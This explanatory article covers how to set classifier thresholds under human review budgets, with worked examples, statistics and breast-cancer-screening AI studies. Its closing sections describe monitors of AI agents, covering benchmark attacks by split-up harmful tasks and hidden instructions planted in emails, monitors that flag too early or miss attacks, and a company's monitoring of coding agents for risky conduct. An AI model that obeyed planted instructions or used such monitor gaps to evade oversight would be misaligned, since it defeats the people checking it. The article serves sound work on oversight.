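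Comparing the joint threshold with the machine alone shows whether adding human review is worthwhile, and comparing it with people alone shows whether using the machine is worthwhile. Here, people working alone judge 120 of the 1,000 boxes, chosen at random, and find only 12 cars. They would do much better if the budget covered most of the boxes. The gap between 0.824 and 0.926 is the benefit of changing the threshold, and the gap between 0.900 and 0.926 is the benefit of choosing which boxes to review first.

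Each baseline should use its own best threshold. Random review at a threshold of 0.2 gives an F1 of only 0.845, and comparing against that would make the order of review look three times as valuable as it is.

The curve can also show how much time a method saves. With the machine-only threshold, F1 reaches 0.824 after 85 reviews and rises no further. At a threshold of 0.4, reviewers reach the same F1 after 33 reviews.

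The joint threshold can't do worse than the machine-only threshold on the choosing set, because the search includes both and keeps the better one, so whether it is a real improvement can only be determined on the test set.

### How much of the difference is chance

A different set of photographs would have given slightly different results. Resampling, also called bootstrapping, estimates how much they would vary. A program draws cases at random from the test set until it has a new set of the same size, with some cases appearing more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the result, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. If several boxes come from one photograph, the program should draw whole photographs.

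To compare two thresholds, the program should calculate both results on each new set and record the difference, because an unusually easy set raises both results. With 100 cars in the test set, the joint threshold (0.2) leads the machine-only threshold (0.6) by 0.102, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.16. It leads a threshold of 0.4 by 0.025, with an interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.06. The test would therefore support lowering the threshold from 0.6, but it wouldn't show whether 0.2 is better than 0.4. With 400 cars, the second interval would be about half as wide and would probably exclude zero.

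These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of cases. If two people did all the reviewing, resampling the cases can't show how a third reviewer would have done, so the team should also report each reviewer's results separately.

The best-scoring threshold in a search usually looks better than it is. Suppose ten thresholds all have a true F1 of 0.90, and chance typically moves each measurement by 0.02. If those errors were independent, the highest measured F1 would average about 0.93. Neighbouring thresholds flag mostly the same cases, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, though still present.

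Choosing a threshold on the same cases used to test it can inflate the measured detection rate by a large amount. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested software that watches AI agents for misuse. In one group of tests, most of the monitors flagged harm at the right moment in 14% to 50% of harmful cases when the threshold was chosen on the test cases themselves. Choosing it on separate cases lowered the figure by about 12 percentage points on average for the main model. Part of that drop may have come from the small number of cases set aside for choosing the threshold.

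### Cases that nobody labelled

A team that labels only the flagged cases can't measure recall, because it doesn't know how many true cases the machine left out. A study of past mammograms shows how much this can matter. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed 115,973 British women for 39 months after a mammogram. Their AI system flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found at the time. When they added cancers that appeared later, the figure fell to 54%. (The radiologist who read each mammogram first managed 44% on that wider count, and some of the later cancers may not have been visible yet.)

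Most teams can't wait three years, but they can label a random sample of unflagged cases. If 1% of unflagged cases were really positive, a sample of *n* would contain none with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 cases. So a team that labels about 300 and finds no positives can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unflagged cases are positive. For other sample sizes with no positives, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It also works for false alarms. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) found none among 80 legitimate explanations that an AI model had written for its payments, and reported the false alarm rate as at most 3.8% instead of zero.

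A single positive in the sample raises the number needed to about 475, and two raise it to about 630. The team should fix the sample size in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding cases until the result looks good enough. They should also plan for more than 300 cases, because even if the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will contain at least one positive 78% of the time.

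A "1% miss rate" can also mean that the machine misses 1% of the true cases, which is much harder to show. Of 10,000 boxes a day, 1,000 contain a car, and the car detector leaves 8,310 boxes unflagged at a threshold of 0.2. If 1% of those unflagged boxes contained a car, the detector would miss 83 cars, or about 8% of the total. If it missed only 1% of the cars, 10 of the 8,310 unflagged boxes would contain one, a rate of 0.12%. To show that, people would have to check about 2,500 unflagged boxes over several days without finding a car, which would take more than ten hours at 15 seconds a box.

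Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where most missed cases are likely to be, can make the estimate more precise for the same effort. Each sampled case then counts for the number of cases it represents. If the team labels 1 in 5 boxes scored from 0.1 to 0.2 and 1 in 50 of the rest, a car found in the first group counts as 5 and a car found in the second counts as 50.

### When the labels are wrong

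The labels come from people, who miss things. Barami, Manelis-Baram and colleagues (2024) trained a program to find repetitive movements such as hand flapping, in *Automated Analysis of Stereotypical Movements in Videos of Children With Autism*. Students had already watched 580 hours of video and marked these movements, which took up about 3.5% of the footage. Against the students' labels, the program had a recall of 88% but a precision of only 37%.

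Two other people then judged 1,456 short clips from the test videos without knowing what the program or the students had decided. They found a repetitive movement in 51% of the clips that had counted as false positives, and no such movement in about 10% of the apparent misses. With the new labels, precision was 67% and recall was 93%.

The 37% precision was measured on whole recordings, while the other precision figure comes from clips with equal numbers of hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. But if 51% of the false positives in the whole recordings were also real movements, precision there would be about 69%, so the improvement is probably not due to the different mix of cases. The rule for combining the two people's judgements favoured the program, since a clip counted as positive if either person saw a movement. The recall of 93% is less certain, because most of each recording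 is unflagged video and the clips contain little of it.

Errors like these can lead a team to set the threshold too high. The true cases that annotators overlook are often faint and so likely to have low scores. Suppose 10 of the 40 "false" boxes scored from 0.2 to 0.4 in the car example really contain a car. After perfect review, F1 would be 0.854 at a threshold of 0.4 and 0.952 at 0.2. The original labels give 0.901 and 0.947, which makes the gain from the lower threshold look about half as large as it is. Under those labels, a reviewer who kept any of the 10 cars would also be marked wrong.

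Before choosing a threshold, a team should have someone recheck a sample of cases, including some where the classifier and the labels disagree and some where they agree. That person shouldn't know what the classifier predicted or how each case was labeled. Rechecking only the false positives can raise measured precision but never lower it.

### Ties and drift

Sometimes no threshold meets the budget because too many cases share the same score. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested rated suspicion from 1 to 10. If 20% of harmless cases get the top score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 20%. In one set of tests, one monitor could not flag fewer than 63% of the harmless cases, although the budget allowed 10%. This happened even though the researchers had averaged five ratings for each score, which gives finer steps between scores.

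Srivastava and Paul had the same problem with a system that could block payments. They aimed to block at most 1% of legitimate sessions, but the system blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% in three versions of the test. The only threshold sure to stay under 1% would have blocked nothing. When people review the flagged cases, a team can keep to its budget by sending reviewers a random share of the tied cases. Either way, the team should report both its target and the share the system actually flagged.

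A threshold that fits the review budget in testing can also stop fitting it later. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI system silently at 12 screening sites in London in 2023, using thresholds based on mammograms from 2016. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

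The system still ranked mammograms about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods. A team that checked only AUC would have missed that the system was flagging far more women than planned.

Measuring the share of cases flagged requires no labels, so a team can check it every day. At a threshold of 0.2, the car detector flags about 1,690 of 10,000 boxes. If boxes were independent, chance would rarely move that number by more than 75. Real days vary more, as the London data did from week to week, but a count of 2,200 would be a good reason to label a fresh sample. An unchanged count doesn't prove that accuracy is unchanged, so the team still has to keep labelling some cases at random.

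Different equipment can have the same effect as drift. Blum, Morant and colleagues applied one threshold to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). The threshold flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from one type and 5.0% of those from another, and in the second group it caught only 66% of the cancers. Using a separate threshold for each type reduced the overall share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more of the cancers that screening had detected. The improvement could be smaller in practice, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested these thresholds on the same mammograms, and those from one type of machine included only 21 cancers.

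### Live and simulated results in breast screening

In many European countries, two people read each mammogram and further readers settle disagreements, a step called arbitration. Researchers have tested several ways for AI to take over part of this work. The broadest comparison of workflows is the Scottish GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), which compared 17 workflows on 10,889 women. The study used four of the AI system's six preset thresholds, or operating points, from OP1, which flagged the fewest women, to OP4, which flagged the most.

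Only one workflow ran live. Two people read every mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI flagged for recall at OP2, two or three senior readers looked again. This happened for 1,345 women. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer. The researchers used the recorded decisions to calculate what would have happened under the other workflows.

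The changes below are relative to ordinary double reading, which found 106 cancers. They assume one senior reader for each extra look.

| How AI is used | Threshold | Evidence | Human reads | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra look at women only the AI would recall | OP2 | Live | +6% | +11 | +11.3% |
| Extra look at women only the AI would recall | OP1 | Simulated | +4% | +10 | +9.3% |
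| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | OP1 | Simulated | −44% | −1 | −5.8% |
| AI replaces the second reader when it and the first reader both clear the woman | OP3 | Simulated | −37% | 0 | −12.2% |
| Replacement at OP3 with an extra look at OP2 | OP3, OP2 | Partly live | −31% | +11 | −0.8% |
| Three similar combinations | OP2 or OP3, with OP1 or OP2 | Simulated | −33% to −36% | +9 or +10 | −2.9% to −5.6% |

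Six other combinations found 7 to 11 more cancers and saved 19 to 40% of the reads, but recalled more women. The remaining three workflows replaced the second reader at other thresholds and saved at most 44% of the reads.

De Vries and colleagues specified all 17 workflows in advance and named the combination of OP3 and OP2 as the main one, so its result isn't exaggerated by picking a winner afterwards. If a clinic now chooses whichever of the other 16 had the best result, that result could be exaggerated because it was selected after the fact.

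The 11 additional cancers are the strongest result because real readers found them. The savings are less certain. The workflow missed none of the 106 cancers that ordinary reading found, but by the rule of three, it could still miss up to about 3% of such cancers. Nobody yet knows how many cancers both the readers and the AI overlooked, because the three-year follow-up isn't complete. The simulations also assume that readers would make the same decisions with AI as their partner, and experiments with radiologists show that they may not. About a tenth of the mammograms were unsuitable for the AI, so a 31% saving on the rest would be about 28% across all women.

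The savings are measured in reads, not minutes. The main workflow saves 31% if one senior reader takes the extra look, 25% if two do and 19% if three do. Most of those extra looks took no more than 30 seconds, though, while ordinary arbitration takes one to two minutes. In their simulation, Kelly and colleagues converted reads to time by counting each arbitration read as five ordinary ones. Replacing the second reader with AI cut human reads by 43%, but arbitration reads rose by 60%, so the saving in time was only 32%.

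When savings are this large, "people alone for the same time" is an important baseline, because a clinic could save about half its reads without AI by having one person read each mammogram. In a rough comparison using Kelly and colleagues' figures, the first reader alone found 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women, two readers found about 8.6, and one reader with AI found 10.2 in the simulation. Adding AI therefore raised detection more than adding a second reader did, although it also needed more arbitration than single reading would.

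Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies covering about a million mammograms. With AI, screening found about as many cancers as without it (a ratio of 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.07). The effect on recalls and workload depended on how the clinics used AI (95% intervals in brackets):

| How AI is used | Cancers found, compared with usual reading | Women recalled |
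|---|---|---|
| Decides how many people read each mammogram, if any | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07) | 0.89 |
| Replaces one of two readers | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.05) | 1.12 |
| Marks suspicious areas for the reader | 1.31 (0.90 to 1.91) | No clear increase |

Letting AI decide how many people read each mammogram cut the number of initial reads by 44 to 70%. When AI replaced one of the two readers, the interval for recalls was wide (0.90 to 1.39), partly because the studies used different thresholds and arbitration rules. Only two studies tested AI marks on the image.

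Most of this evidence comes from simulations. Sossavi and colleagues describe all but two of the studies as simulations, although their table lists two more that compared real services before and after they adopted AI. One of the simulations used its test data to set the threshold.

Larger live studies support the claim that AI can help. De Vries and colleagues cite early results from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which an AI score decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial found one more cancer per 1,000 women with 44% less reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. They chose when to use the AI, so other differences between the groups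 could explain part of the gap.

### Choosing a threshold for ruling out cancer

A more drastic way to save time is to let AI clear the lowest-scoring mammograms without a human reader. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) calculated what would have happened if AI had done this with 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women with cancer.

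The first threshold tested, a score of 0.20, maximised sensitivity plus specificity. It would have removed 75% of the radiologists' caseload, including 223 cancers. Radiologists had missed 82 of those, so the AI would have missed 141 that they had found.

Radiologists might read the remaining mammograms more carefully. They had originally missed 66 cancers in that group, and if they now found 30% of them, the net loss would fall from 141 to 121. Even finding all 66 would leave 75 more missed cancers than before.

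At a threshold of 0.05, AI would have removed 36% of the caseload and missed 30 cancers that radiologists had found. The remaining mammograms included 129 cancers that radiologists had missed. Finding 30% of those would add about 39 cancers, more than the 30 lost.

Bernstein and colleagues stress that the 30% is only an illustration. Their figures show how strongly the threshold depends on it:

| Share of previously missed cancers that radiologists now find | Highest threshold with no net loss | Caseload removed |
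|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

A 30% improvement seems optimistic if it has to come from cancer being more common among the mammograms radiologists read. Removing the lowest-scoring 36% raises the share with cancer only from 0.76% to 1.1%, whereas the experiment in which radiologists missed far fewer cancers raised it from about 1% to 50%. Having fewer mammograms to read could also help. A clinic could test for the improvement directly by giving radiologists the smaller caseload, letting them spend the saved time on it, and counting the cancers they find.

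### How review capacity limits the monitoring of AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by using other software, such as email or a web browser. A monitor reads the record of what an agent did and gives it a suspicion score, and people check the records that score above a threshold. Misuse is rare, so nearly all the flagged records are harmless. The number of reviews available therefore determines the false-alarm rate a team can afford:

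allowed false-alarm rate ≈ reviews available / harmless records.

Reviewing 200 of 100,000 records a day is a review rate of 0.2%. Pramod and colleagues allowed 10% in their benchmark, which would mean 10,000 reviews a day for the same traffic. If 10 of the 100,000 records were harmful and the monitor caught 94% of them, reviewers would find about 9 among the 10,000 flagged records. Recall measured at a 10% review rate doesn't show what share of harmful records the monitor would catch at 0.2%.

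The benchmark contains about 6,200 artificial records with two kinds of attack. In one, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. In the other, an outside source such as an email contains hidden instructions for the agent. A monitor that saw the whole record but rated only the agent's latest action caught 94% of the split-up tasks and nearly all the hidden instructions, within the 10% limit.

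Those figures include flags raised anywhere in the record. When Pramod and colleagues counted only first flags raised after the agent's first harmful step and before the task was complete, the same monitor's result for split-up tasks fell to 43%. Most of the other flags came too early. A reviewer who gets an early flag may see nothing harmful yet and clear the record.

The choice of harmless examples also matters. With most models, the monitors that rated actions still flagged 28 to 48% of the records in which agents refused to take the first harmful step. If refusals are common in real use, a threshold that meets the 10% limit on ordinary records will send reviewers more work than they can handle.

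*Agentic Commerce Bench* tests fraud detection for agents that spend money. Srivastava and Paul, who work for a company in this field, generated artificial payment sessions using statistics from real ones. They adjusted the same detectors to different review budgets, each a share of the legitimate sessions:

| Review budget | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.44 |
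| 20% | 0.69 |

Picking sessions at random would catch 1% of fraud at the smallest budget and 20% at the largest, so the detectors help most when reviews are scarce. Raising the budget from 5% to 10% brought no improvement. Tied scores may be the reason, since the detectors flagged only 6.5% of legitimate sessions when the budget allowed 10%.

The budget has to apply to the whole system. Srivastava and Paul calculate that seven detectors, each allowed to flag 10% of sessions, would together send 47% to review. Overall recall can also obscure failures on particular types of fraud. At the 10% budget, the detectors did no better than chance on 8 of the 20 types, including sellers who charged more than their listed price.

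For very small payments, no threshold makes individual review worthwhile. The median payment was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assumed that a review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running the system on the test sessions would cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. With the same detectors, the system would break even at a median payment of about $0.05. Below that, Srivastava and Paul suggest reviewing an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, instead of reviewing each payment.

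OpenAI has described a monitor for its own coding agents that works at a much larger scale. The monitor had checked tens of millions of records over five months, according to a March news report, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). About 1,000 records raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests by staff. That is at most about one record in 10,000, compared with the one in ten that Pramod and colleagues allowed.

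OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but those incidents may be easier to detect than ones employees don't notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. Random sampling helps little when misuse is this rare, because showing that fewer than one unflagged record in a million is harmful would require people to check about three million and find no harmful ones. Planting known attacks takes far fewer reviews, but it measures only how well the monitor catches attacks like the planted ones.
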